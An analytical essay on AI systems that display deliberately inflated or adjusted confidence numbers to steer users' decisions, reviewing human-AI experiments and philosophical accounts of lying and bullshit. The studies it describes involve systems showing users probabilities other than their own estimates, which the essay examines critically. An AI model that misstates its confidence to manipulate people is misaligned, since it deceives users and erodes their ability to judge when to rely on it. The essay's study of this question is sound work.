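# When AI confidence numbers are chosen for their effect: bullshit or lying?

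## What is a confidence number chosen for its effect on decisions?

A confidence number is a probability that an AI system shows beside a recommendation, such as 87% next to a proposed diagnosis or 70% next to a forecast of rain. Most systems that sort cases into categories already compute such a probability. Designers display it so that people can tell which recommendations to trust and which to check.

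Engineers normally try to make an AI system's confidence number as accurate as they can. In 2022, three researchers at Stanford University reported that people sometimes make better decisions when the system looks more confident than it has reason to be, and others have since proposed other ways to alter the number. Altering it on purpose looks like lying. It may instead be what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without interest in whether it is true, because someone who picks a number purely for its effect may have no such interest. Whether either word fits depends on how people produce these numbers and how the numbers affect readers.

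The *internal estimate* is the system's best estimate of the probability that its recommendation is correct. The *displayed confidence* is the number the user sees. The *display rule* is the function that converts the internal estimate into the displayed confidence; in an ordinary system, the two are the same. When a designer chooses the rule only for its effect on users' decisions, the result is *tuned confidence*.

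### What calibration promises

Confidence numbers are *calibrated* when they match how often the recommendations are right. If 70 of 100 recommendations marked 70% turn out right, the label is calibrated. If only 55 do, the system is overconfident, and if 85 do, it is underconfident. To measure miscalibration over a range of confidence numbers, researchers sort the recommendations into bins by confidence, find the gap between confidence and hit rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. This average is the *expected calibration error*, and it is zero when calibration is perfect.

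Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as calibrated, relative to a way of grouping cases, if the probability it gives for each case equals the average frequency within that case's group. This is easy to achieve with coarse groups. Suppose two systems each make 200 recommendations and get 140 right. One marks everything 70%. The other marks half its recommendations 90% and gets 90 of those right, and marks the rest 50% and gets 50 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide when to follow its recommendations.

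### Why people use accurate numbers badly

*Reliance* means acting on the system's recommendation instead of one's own judgment. A user who wants to be right as often as possible should follow the advice when it is more likely to be right than they are. Someone who gets 65% of similar cases right alone should take advice marked 80% confident and ignore advice marked 55%. Applying this rule requires both probabilities, but the system supplies only the one for its advice.

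People are poor judges of how much to rely on an AI. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of the questions correctly on their own. The researchers then told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time and showed them its answers. Participants' accuracy rose to 49.8%, about 26 percentage points below what they would have scored by copying every answer if the AI had matched its past accuracy. Their own confidence contributed to the gap. Each additional point of confidence reduced the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%.

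Trust built up over earlier cases also changes how a user acts on a confidence number. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors a simulated diagnostic assistant whose confidence numbers came from the same calibrated process throughout, and asked them after every case how much they trusted it. Doctors who had first disagreed with the assistant switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

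Even a careful user can't always make the best decisions from a calibrated confidence number. Suppose a system reports 70% confidence for each of 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. The doctor knows something the system doesn't, which divides the patients into two groups of 50. The system is right about 45 patients in one group and 25 in the other, so 70% is correct for the hundred but wrong for each group. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) recounts an earlier theorem of this kind: a rational expert who relies more on advice as its calibrated confidence rises may never reach the best possible decisions. The paper's remedy is to align the system's confidence with the user's, so that the outcome never becomes less likely as both grow more confident of it. Nalisnick and colleagues describe this as, in effect,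 calibrating the system separately for each level of the user's own confidence. The adjusted number still depends on how often the outcome occurs.

### Fitting the number to the user

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, fitted the displayed confidence number to people's behaviour instead of keeping it calibrated.

The researchers first collected data on how people take advice. Participants placed a marker on a sliding scale between two answers, where the middle meant "no idea" and the ends meant certainty. A second marker then showed the advice, and participants could move their own. There were four tasks of 32 questions each: which period a painting comes from, which American city a photograph shows, whether a Reddit comment is sarcastic, and whether a person described by census data has a high or low income. Confidence raised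 participants' pay when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. They got no feedback during the task on which answers were right.

The advice was the average of answers from an earlier group of people who had worked without help, and no AI model took part. The "internal estimate" in the main experiment on tuned confidence was therefore an average of slider positions. Averaging people's answers made the advice sensibly unsure on hard questions, and it was roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

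The researchers used nearly 8,000 answers from 246 participants to build a two-stage model of human behaviour. People moved their marker only about half the time after seeing advice, so the first stage, which the researchers call activation, predicts whether a person will change her answer. The second, integration, predicts by how much. Each stage is a small neural network that takes the person's first answer, the advice and its confidence, and facts such as age and education. The integration network accounted for 73% of the variation in how far answers moved among people who were not in its training data.

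Next comes the display rule. It works on *log-odds*: a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Write A for the log-odds of the advice, positive for one answer and negative for the other. The rule is

g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A) · (α|A| + β)))

with α and β both zero or greater. The sign keeps the recommended answer the same, so only the confidence can change. In terms of odds, the rule raises the odds in favour of the recommendation to the power α and then multiplies them by e^β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves the number alone. With α = 1 and β = 1, an internal estimate of 60% appears as 80%, one of 80% appears as 92%, and nothing ever appears below 73%. So α governs how steeply displayed confidence climbs, and β sets a floor under it.

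As long as α is above zero, every internal estimate gets its own displayed number. Such a rule is *invertible*, meaning that anyone who knew α and β could calculate the estimate from the displayed number.

To choose α and β, the researchers ran the altered advice through their model of human behaviour and looked for the values that made the final answers best. They scored an answer by its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Putting 90% on the right answer costs 0.11, and putting 90% on the wrong one costs 2.30. For each question the expected loss is

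(1 − p) · L(first answer) + p · L(revised answer)

where p is the chance that the person changes her answer. Both p and the revised answer depend on the displayed number. The truth enters this formula, since L compares the human's answer with the correct one. What the formula lacks is any penalty for a gap between displayed confidence and internal estimate. If a larger gap lowers the human's loss, the fitting procedure widens it.

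An altered confidence number can lead to better decisions than an accurate one. Vodrahalli and colleagues work through a simplified case in which people either keep their own answer or adopt the advice. These people overrate themselves slightly, so they switch only if the advice's confidence exceeds their own by more than ten points. Suppose a user is 72% sure of her answer, and is right 72% of the time when she feels that sure, while the AI's internal estimate for its advice is 80%. Shown 80%, she keeps her own answer, because the gap is only eight points. Shown 83%, she switches, and her expected loss drops from 0.59 to 0.50, because the benefit of using the better advice far outweighs the tiny loss from the three-point exaggeration. When the internal estimate is close to 50%, the same calculation favors leaving it unaltered, since the exaggeration needed to make her switch would do more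 damage than the advice is worth.

The rule fitted to the real data had a large β. Displayed confidence jumped as soon as the advice favoured either answer. The researchers took this to suggest that people have little use for advice below a certain level of confidence.

### What the altered number achieved

The team recruited 50 new American participants per task and randomly gave each person either the plain or the altered advice, so about 25 people received each kind. Final accuracy and confidence in the correct answer were higher with the altered advice in nearly all the tasks. People also changed their answers more often, by 3.3% on average. The team then tested the rule learned from Americans on 50 people per task in the United Kingdom, using only the art and city tasks. The British participants' accuracy was 5.2 points higher overall with the altered advice.

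| Task | People alone | Advice alone | Gain from altered number, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | +8.5 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | +1.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | not run |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | not run |

The city result alone, a difference of 1.7 points between two groups of about 25, could easily be chance. The gain in accuracy is statistically significant when both countries are pooled (p = 0.009), so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

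The table also suggests that the effect comes from the advice being more accurate than the participants. In the art task, the advice outscored unaided participants by 26 points. Someone who copied it every time would have scored 90%, so almost anything that made people defer more would have raised their scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues saw the larger gains in art and cities, the two tasks with the most accurate advice, and they list as a limitation that the advice was generally better than the participants. They also did not test experts, and they treated users as static, although people may adapt to a system they use for months.

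A smaller experiment in the appendix bears more directly on honesty. Vodrahalli and colleagues tried display rules that discard all information about certainty. One placed the advice marker at 0.95 for every painting, on a scale where 0 is undecided and 1 is certain, whatever the internal estimate. Users could not work back to the estimate, because a near-guess and a near-certainty looked identical on the screen. With about 25 people per group, and after an adjustment for how the groups started out, accuracy rose by 29.1 points under the constant display, 28.5 under the fitted curve and 19.0 under the plain advice. The groups are too small to rank the two altered displays, but on this task people did about as well with a number that never varied as with one that followed the estimate. The researchers still preferred the fitted curve, because it led more people to revise their answers.

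In their ethics statement, they consider whether changing the confidence amounts to misleading the user, and they concede that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user." They add that the method is not suitable for practical use and that they meant to show why designers should model human behaviour. In the discussion, they describe the change as a nudge, a term from behavioural economics for a change in presentation that steers people while leaving their options open. They argue that people are bad at intuitive probability, so a user who reads 0.7 may not take in what it implies, and a modified number could help her do so.

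The two descriptions conflict, because a user who has been misled holds a false belief about the advice, while one who has absorbed the information better holds a truer belief. The experiment cannot settle which happened. It recorded people's answers and their confidence in them, but did not measure how often they thought advice marked 90% would be right.

### Correcting for how people read probabilities

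Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, also alter the number, but they aim at the user's perception of it. They start from prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to that theory people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The standard formula for the weight a person gives to a stated probability p is

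w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where a smaller γ means more distortion and γ = 1 means none. For Americans the researchers took γ = 0.71 from an international survey. On that value a stated 90% feels like roughly 79%, and a stated 10% like roughly 17%.

The correction applies the formula in reverse. If people treat 90% as though it were 80%, a system whose calibrated estimate is 80% should display 90% to leave the user with 80% in mind. The inverse has no simple closed form, so the researchers use an approximation that is off by about one percentage point on average.

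Two experiments with online workers tested the prospect-theory correction. In one, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers, who rated how likely they were to approve a loan and could revise the rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases under one of five displays: the raw network output, a calibrated version, each of these with the correction added, or a control in which outcomes were random. Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Calibration plus the correction produced the closest match in both experiments, and its advantage over every other display was significant, except over the correction without calibration in the loan task. Participants rated all the displays about equally trustworthy, apart from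 the random control, which scored lowest.

This is good evidence that the correction changes behaviour. It is weaker evidence that people decided well, because the study measured agreement with the predictions, not the quality of the outcome. Nizri and colleagues also did not check whether people who were shown 90% believed 80%. Kahneman and Tversky inferred their weights from choices between gambles, and a person can give a probability too little weight in a choice while understanding what it means. If that happens here, the correction leaves the user with a false belief even though it corrects her choices.

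Nizri's rule still has a different aim from Vodrahalli's. It is meant to make the probability in the user's mind equal the system's estimate, and its success can be judged without looking at any decision. Under Vodrahalli's rule, the system would lead the user to believe whatever probability improved her answers, regardless of its own estimate.

### When altered confidence does harm

When altering a confidence number helps, whether to raise or lower it depends on what the designer wants to achieve. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, first practising with a network that was right 94% of the time and then working alone. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or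 100%, and a third saw only the network's verdicts. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated when judging later cells, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. Its members had become less sure of themselves in general, which novices needed, but had not learned which cells were hard. Understated confidence was therefore best for training, while in the Stanford experiments overstated confidence improved people's immediate answers.

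Other experiments found that miscalibrated confidence made AI advice less useful. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify the city in a photograph with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 70% for one third of them (calibrated), 80% for another third (overconfident) and 60% for the rest (underconfident). The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with calibrated numbers, 7.2 with overconfident ones and 6.5 with underconfident ones. The overconfident display raised the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 28% to 41%, and only 26% of the people who saw it recognised that the AI was overconfident.

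City photographs were also one of Vodrahalli's tasks, so the most likely reason for the contrast is the quality of the advice. Li's participants could identify about 65% of the photographs without help, only five points below the AI, compared with a 17-point gap in the Stanford city task. Those who saw calibrated numbers gained 11.9 points, reaching about 77%, which is better than the AI alone. They evidently did this by choosing when to follow its advice, and pressure to defer undermines that choice.

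In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a bigger gap and present it as partly at odds with the Stanford result. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a scripted AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Accuracy rose by 20 points where the confidence was calibrated and by 2 where it was not. But they judged calibration puzzle by puzzle, counting a wrong answer with high confidence or a right answer with low confidence as "miscalibrated", so the label was always misleading on those puzzles. An invertible rule like Vodrahalli's exaggerates confidence without reversing its order. The study therefore shows how much damage a misleading signal does in a particular case, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that inflates every number. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

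Both the harm and the benefit of an inflated number may fade as users learn to discount it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge, from its confidence alone, whether an AI was right, and told them the answer after each of 50 trials. At the start, people took a displayed 50% to mean about 65%. With an overconfident AI, they judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten, matching people who saw an undistorted display. They had learned to discount the number. The exception was a reversed scale, on which high confidence meant a likely error, and 44% never learned to use it. If users discount an inflated number this quickly, a benefit that depends on their taking it at face value should fade wherever they learn the outcomes, which Vodrahalli's participants did not.

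Telling people outright that the numbers are distorted creates its own problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 participants during a practice phase whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback on every practice case. About three quarters of those shown distorted numbers now recognised the distortion. But they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before, and began to reject good advice. Participants gained 8.0 points with the overconfident AI, 7.0 with the underconfident one and 12.5 with the calibrated one.

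## What did Frankfurt mean by bullshit, and how does it differ from lying?

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* first appeared as a journal essay in 1986 and became a bestseller when Princeton University Press reissued it as a short book in 2005. Frankfurt thought most people were confident they could recognise bullshit, but that nobody had a theory of it. He warned that people use the word loosely, often just as an insult, so any strict definition would be somewhat arbitrary.

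### From humbug to bullshit

Frankfurt starts with "humbug", a politer word than bullshit. The philosopher Max Black had defined it as deceptive misrepresentation of one's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes, "short of lying" and often pretentious. To work out what Black meant, Frankfurt considers a man who lies about how much money is in his pocket. If the lie works, the victim ends up with a false belief about the money and another about the man's mind, because she thinks he believes what he told her. As Frankfurt reads Black, someone who talks humbug aims mainly to create the second kind of false belief, about the speaker's own mind.

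Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who goes on about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance its founders enjoyed. The orator wants his listeners to take him for a patriot with deep feelings about his country's origins. He isn't trying to mislead them about American history, and he doesn't much care what they believe about it.

Black's definition fits the orator well, but Frankfurt thinks it misses what is essential to bullshit, so he turns to an anecdote about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a run-over dog. He replied, in disgust, that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt doubts that it happened quite like this, and he calls the reaction, as Pascal tells it, absurdly intolerant. On his reading, Pascal was not lying, since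 she did feel bad, but she described her feeling far more specifically than she had grounds to, without asking herself whether the description was right. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit.

Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his indifference to the truth. He wants his audience to think he is trying to tell them how things are, when the truth of his words is of no central interest to him. Frankfurt says he misrepresents his "enterprise", meaning what he is up to. In a bull session, by contrast, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to what he says. Their talk is as loosely tied to the truth as bullshit is, but Frankfurt does not count it as bullshit because nobody is pretending otherwise.

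Mukerji (2018), in *What is Fake News?*, treats the two elements as separate conditions. The speaker must be indifferent to the truth and must hide that indifference. He tests them on the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, which once reported that an extra football World Cup had just begun in the United States. The writers didn't try to get the story right, but they didn't hide this, so the story is satire rather than bullshit. Pascal's remark doesn't clearly fit the second condition, since it is hard to see what she was concealing. Frankfurt calls it bullshit only when it is taken as a serious report of how she felt, which is how Wittgenstein seems to have taken it.

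The second condition is important for confidence numbers. A doctor who sees 87% beside a diagnosis will naturally take it for the system's actual estimate. If the designers explained on the screen that they had picked the number for its effect on her, and she understood this, they would no longer be pretending, so the number would not be bullshit, however little they cared about accuracy.

### What the liar has to believe

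Frankfurt writes that "it is impossible for someone to lie unless he thinks he knows the truth." A liar has to believe that his statement is false. To lie well, he must also keep track of the surrounding facts so that the falsehood fits them. A bullshitter doesn't need to believe that his statement is true or that it is false. He considers the facts only insofar as they affect his chances of getting away with it. This is why Frankfurt thinks bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are.

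Frankfurt distinguishes bullshitters from liars by how the falsity of a statement affects the speaker's decision to make it. Most people treat falsity as a reason against making a statement, though often a weak one that other reasons outweigh. The rare liar whom St Augustine described, who lies for the pleasure of deceiving, treats it as a reason in favour. The bullshitter does not treat it as a reason either way. A salesman who would rather not say something false about a car, but does so to get the sale, is therefore an ordinary liar. Having a further purpose does not make him a bullshitter, since nearly all liars have one.

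Bullshit can also be true, since a bullshitter may happen to get the facts right. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing. The fault in a counterfeit lies in how someone made it, so examining an exact copy wouldn't reveal it.

Bullshit doesn't have to be sloppy, either. Frankfurt finds some of the clearest examples in advertising, public relations and politics, where "exquisitely sophisticated craftsmen" use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word right. They can be very exacting about everything except whether what they say is true. The Stanford researchers took similar care when they fitted their display rule, but that care doesn't settle whether the rule is bullshit.

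### Lying and bullshitting at once

In the 1986 essay, Frankfurt mostly writes as though lying and bullshitting exclude each other, saying that the bullshitter intends neither to report the truth nor to conceal it. He qualified this in 2002, in a reply to a critical essay by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen. *Deeper into Argumentative Bullshit* (Mukerji and Mannino, 2022) quotes the passage. Frankfurt presumes that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is, which makes their advertisements bullshit. But, he adds, an advertiser may also know, or later learn, something bad about the product. If he then chooses to convey something he knows to be false, he is lying as well as bullshitting.

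This change separates what a speaker believes about a statement from whether that belief influenced the decision to make it. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) point out that people can know something and not care about it. They imagine a Fourth of July orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree even though her own research has convinced her it never happened. She is lying because she asserts what she believes is false, and she is also bullshitting because she only wants to look patriotic. Similarly, in *Bullshit Assertion*, Kotzee (2019) describes a guest at an art gallery who tries to seem cultured by telling his hosts that Eskimos have a hundred words for snow, which he knows is untrue.

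Jerry, another of Stokke and Fallis's characters, would rather watch television than go to a friend's house, so he says he is having dinner with his mother. Most philosophers in this area would say Jerry is lying, not bullshitting. He needs his friend to believe one particular thing, and he knows it is false.

Whether the cherry-tree orator lies depends on what a lie is. In the original essay, Frankfurt says that his orator would be lying only if he meant to give his audience beliefs that he himself thinks false. The cherry-tree orator has no such aim, so by that standard she isn't lying. Stokke and Fallis count her as a liar because they require only that the speaker assert something she believes to be false. The dispute matters little for the advertiser, who normally wants customers to believe him. It probably matters little for confidence numbers either, since any effect they have presumably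 comes from changing how likely the user thinks the advice is to be right.

Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, thinks Frankfurt's essay contradicts itself. Frankfurt says that bullshit requires no belief about what is true, which Reitsma takes to mean that indifference is optional, but Frankfurt also says that indifference is the essence of bullshit. The contradiction seems to disappear if we distinguish having a belief about what is true from caring about what is true. A bullshitter may have a belief about whether his statement is true, but that belief doesn't affect whether he makes it. We need this distinction to explain how the advertiser can both bullshit and lie.

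Reitsma also gives a good example of bullshit without lying. Edwina works on a television commercial for a diet pill. She has used every kind of research to make the commercial persuasive, but she has never considered whether the pill is safe or does anything. She can't be lying about the pill, because she has no belief about it to contradict.

Lying and bullshit can overlap, so a tuned confidence number could be a lie, bullshit, both, or neither. Suppose the internal estimate is 72% and the screen shows 87%.

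| Answer | What would make it the right one |
|---|---|
| Lie only | The designer knows that 87% is too high and counts this against showing it, but wants users to believe it and goes ahead. |
| Bullshit only | The designer has no idea whether 87% is too high. It did well in tests, and she lets users take it for an estimate. |
| Both | The designer knows that 87% is too high, and this carries no weight in her choice. Users take it for an estimate. |
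| Neither | The screen explains that 87% is a prompt chosen for its effect, and users understand that. |

The user would see the same 87% in every row. Only in the last would anything else on the screen be different.

### Cohen's other kind of bullshit

Cohen was interested in a different kind of bullshit. Kotzee relates that Cohen had once read a good deal by followers of the French Marxist Louis Althusser. He found it hard to understand and blamed himself, since he assumed that writing so widely admired could not be full of bullshit. In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), Cohen notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives the noun two meanings, "nonsense, rubbish" and trivial or insincere talk. He wanted an account of the nonsense, whereas Frankfurt had analysed something close to insincere talk, where the speaker's state of mind makes the words bullshit.

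Cohen's main argument concerns an honest reader who believes a piece of bullshit and repeats it in good faith. She cares about the truth, but what she says is still bullshit, so in this sense of the word the fault must lie in the text. Cohen calls this fault *unclarifiable unclarity*. A passage has it if it is obscure and nobody can make it clear, because any clear version would no longer be recognisable as a version of what the author wrote. Cohen excuses good poetry and anything else that is obscure but fruitfully suggestive.

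Cohen declines to define clarity, but he offers a test for unclarity, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. A passage is unclear if adding or removing a "not" leaves it exactly as plausible as before. A passage that passes the test may still be unclear, and Cohen allows that a text can be bullshit in other ways, such as by grossly disregarding logic or evidence, or by speculating about something nobody could ever find out. His example of such speculation is the remark that people spend much more time thinking about sex now than they did a hundred years ago.

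Cohen first meant all this to refute Frankfurt, but later decided that they were describing different things. He still objected to the word "essence", which he thought rash given that Frankfurt had opened the essay by admitting how many things people call bullshit. Cohen also had a practical reason for criticizing texts. Readers can see what an author has written but not the author's motives, and an accusation of not caring about truth may well be false.

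Frankfurt accepted that Cohen's kind of bullshit exists alongside his own, but he objected to the concept of unclarifiable unclarity. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), he asked what counts as clear, since Cohen refuses to say, and how much unclarity makes a text bullshit. He also asked how anyone could know that a text can't be clarified, since it might be difficult because it is original, and scholars might make sense of it later. *Bullshit, trust, and evidence* (Briciu, 2021) reports that Frankfurt also said many of Cohen's own examples can be put clearly and then turn out to be trite. Briciu adds that Brown's test catches only meaningless sentences, which reduces Cohen's bullshit to nonsense. These are fair objections to Cohen's definition, but his honest reader still seems to be repeating bullshit in some ordinary sense of the word.

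Cohen's concept is of little use for confidence numbers, though, because a statement like "87% likely to be correct" is clear. Adding "not" to "this diagnosis is very likely correct" would change what a doctor does. She may still wonder which group of cases the 87% describes, but a designer can clarify that by naming the group. A percentage with no data behind it might count as what Cohen calls hopeless speculation, but the tuned numbers described so far all start from a working estimate.

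Frankfurt's concept fits much better, partly because it allows for bullshit that is true. The Stanford display that showed 0.95 for every painting was accurate whenever the internal estimate was also 0.95, but only by luck, much as a counterfeit can be an exact copy. Frankfurt also thought Pascal's remark was too specific for what she knew, and a number like 87% can have the same fault. "Fairly likely" commits a designer to very little, while 87% suggests that somebody has worked out that the figure is 87 and not 80. If the designer really searched for whatever figure influences users best, that suggestion is false, and the precision helps to hide what the designer was doing.

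Cohen's practical worry still applies. The doctor sees the number but not how people chose it, so she can't tell whether it is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. To find out, someone would have to examine the display rule and ask what its designers were trying to do.

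## What does it take to be indifferent to truth?

Asking what a designer was trying to do helps only if we know which motives amount to indifference to truth. Some cases are easy. In 1973 the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan ended a television interview with two enigmatic sentences. When a colleague later asked what he had meant, he reportedly said he had chosen them for their assonance. Cova (2024) writes in *What's Wrong with Bullshit* that, if the story is true, Lacan fits Frankfurt's definition perfectly. Someone who tunes a confidence number for its effect is harder to classify. She has probably measured the system's accuracy, and she wants the doctor to reach the right diagnosis, but she may not care whether the number on the screen is right.

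Philosophers have proposed many definitions of bullshit since Frankfurt's and have not agreed on one. In *On bullshit and lies*, Zubia Landa (2025) sorts the field by its examples and names two central questions: what it is to be indifferent to truth, and why that differs from lying. Some philosophers keep Frankfurt's idea of indifference and try to distinguish it more exactly from lying. Others think people can bullshit while caring about the truth, and define bullshit by negligence instead. Philosophers in this debate argue mainly from examples, and each has a favourite case but usually has trouble explaining another's.

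### Offering an answer without caring about it

Stokke and Fallis's first definition of bullshitting, from 2017, treats conversation as a shared inquiry in which people pool true information to find out how things are. The inquiry breaks up into smaller *questions under discussion*, such as when the bus leaves or how cold it is outside. A speaker bullshits about one of these questions if she offers an answer without caring whether her evidence supports it or counts against it.

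For example, an orator might tell the story of George Washington and the cherry tree without believing it. Her listeners could think she is answering a question about Washington's childhood, but she doesn't care how that question gets answered. Any other story would do if it made her look just as patriotic.

An ordinary liar does have such an interest. Suppose Louise wants to sell an umbrella to Tom, who is going to Chicago. She tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, although she believes the opposite. She needs Tom to accept a particular answer to a question about the weather, so on the 2017 view she is lying but not bullshitting.

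That verdict requires a generous reading of the definition. Louise would be just as happy to sell the umbrella with a true story. Stokke and Fallis recognize that she "wants to say something false" only in the sense that she wants Tom to accept a particular statement, which she happens to disbelieve. So she cares which answer Tom accepts, but it isn't obvious that she cares whether the answer is true or false, which is what Frankfurt was writing about.

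Cova objects that the definition also covers people who aren't bullshitting. One is a philosophy student who has heard that other specialists reject his teacher's interpretation of a great philosopher. He never looks into it, writes what the teacher wants to read, and passes. Another is Bob, who has an illness with very good days and very bad ones. He is so tired of explaining this that he says "fine" without much thought whenever anyone asks how he is.

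Bob is not a very convincing counterexample. His friends ask because they are worried, and a friend who found out how he picks his answer might well call it bullshit. The student is harder to dismiss. Stokke and Fallis could reply that an exam isn't a real inquiry, but Cova points out that they would then lose an example they need. In that example, which Mukerji and Mannino take from the philosopher Thomas Carson, another student knows almost nothing about the exam question and writes whatever comes to mind, hoping for partial credit. If exams don't count as inquiry, their account implies that she isn't bullshitting either, and she surely is.

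The rambling student would much prefer her answers to be correct, because correct answers earn marks, but she writes them down even when she has no reason to think they are correct. Mukerji and Mannino conclude that she is indifferent to truth in one sense but not in another.

### Would she have said it anyway?

In 2025 Stokke and Fallis returned to Louise's case and compared her with Jerry, who invents a dinner with his mother so that he can stay at home without hurting his friend Ben. Both lie deliberately and want to be believed, yet only Louise seems to be bullshitting the person she lies to.

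A philosopher could refuse to separate them. Perhaps both are bullshitting, since each has some goal beyond deceiving. But nearly every liar has such a goal, so nearly every lie would be bullshit. Or perhaps neither is, as the 2017 view implies. Stokke and Fallis explore a third possibility, which is that Louise's reasons for speaking have nothing to do with what she believes about the weather. On this proposal, a speaker who says something is not guided by the truth if two conditions hold:

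- If she believed it to be true, she would say it for reasons R.
- If she believed it to be false, she would say it for reasons R.

The reason R must be the same whether or not the speaker believes the claim. Louise believes her story is false and tells it to sell the umbrella. If she had believed it, she would still have told it for that reason. Both conditions hold, so she is bullshitting as well as lying. To spare Ben's feelings, Jerry says he is having dinner with his mother. If he had really planned that dinner, he would have said so because it was true. His reason changes with his belief, so he is only lying.

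The test compares the speaker's reasons in the two situations. Jerry would say the same sentence to Ben in either one, so judged by his words alone, he would seem as unresponsive to the facts as Louise. Wanting to make a sale isn't enough to fail the test. An honest shopkeeper may also mention the rain because it sells umbrellas, but she would keep quiet if she thought Chicago would be dry, so she doesn't meet the second condition.

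A lot depends on how finely we describe a speaker's reason. "To get out of the invitation" seems to fit Jerry whether or not his mother is expecting him. And if Louise believed it would rain, she might say so because it was true and merely be glad of the sale. Stokke and Fallis raise this problem and answer that Tom could fairly complain to an umbrella seller who believed her own story, "You're just saying that to sell the umbrella." The same kind of complaint would sound wrong if Jerry really were having dinner with his mother. Those judgments seem right, but they seem so because the description of the characters has already settled that Louise doesn't care about informing Tom. The test is useful once we know someone's motives, but it is much less help in finding them out.

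The test also seems to apply to a student who believes that God created the earth a few thousand years ago, but who gives his biology teacher the expected answers, without believing them, to get the grade. If he came to believe them, he might well still write them for the grade. If so, he meets both conditions and counts as bullshitting, though Cova thinks it would be strange to say so. Perhaps the best reply is that everyone understands exam answers as a display of what the student has learned. But the test as stated can't take this into account, because it considers only the speaker's beliefs and reasons.

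### Two ways to bullshit

Easwaran (2023), in *Bullshit activities*, starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that to mean something is to intend an audience to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention. An honest speaker believes what she says and mainly wants her hearer to believe it by trusting her honesty. A liar has the same aim but thinks what she says is false. Easwaran counts everyone else who makes a statement as bullshitting.

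This leaves two ways to bullshit, because a speaker can lack the aim or the belief. Easwaran illustrates the first with a story from the philosopher John Searle. Italian troops capture an American soldier in the Second World War. He shouts the one line of German poetry he remembers from school, hoping they will take him for a German officer. He doesn't need them to believe the line, or even to understand it. The second way is rarer. A party loyalist who supports her party for its health policies tries to convince an undecided voter, who cares about affordable housing, that the party's plans would lower housing costs. She wants the voter to believe her, but she has no opinion about whether what she says is true.

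In Easwaran's scheme, even a true statement can be bullshit of the first kind. For example, someone who uses accurate statistical jargon mainly to intimidate people who can't follow it is bullshitting. He also allows for degrees of bullshitting. A speaker usually has several aims, and she is bullshitting to the extent that some aim other than being believed comes first.

The scheme's main weakness is that it doesn't allow anyone to lie and bullshit at the same time. The cherry-tree orator counts as a bullshitter and not a liar, although she asserts something she believes is false. The same is true of the defeated rebels in the film *Spartacus*, who each claim to be Spartacus so that the Roman general can't tell which of them is. The philosopher Roy Sorensen classes their claims as a special sort of lie. An advertiser who knowingly makes a false claim and wants customers to believe it counts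 only as a liar, though Frankfurt called him both. Easwaran accepts some mismatch with ordinary usage. He wants a theory that extends to other things people do with words, and he admits that it is inelegant for one category to have two such different halves.

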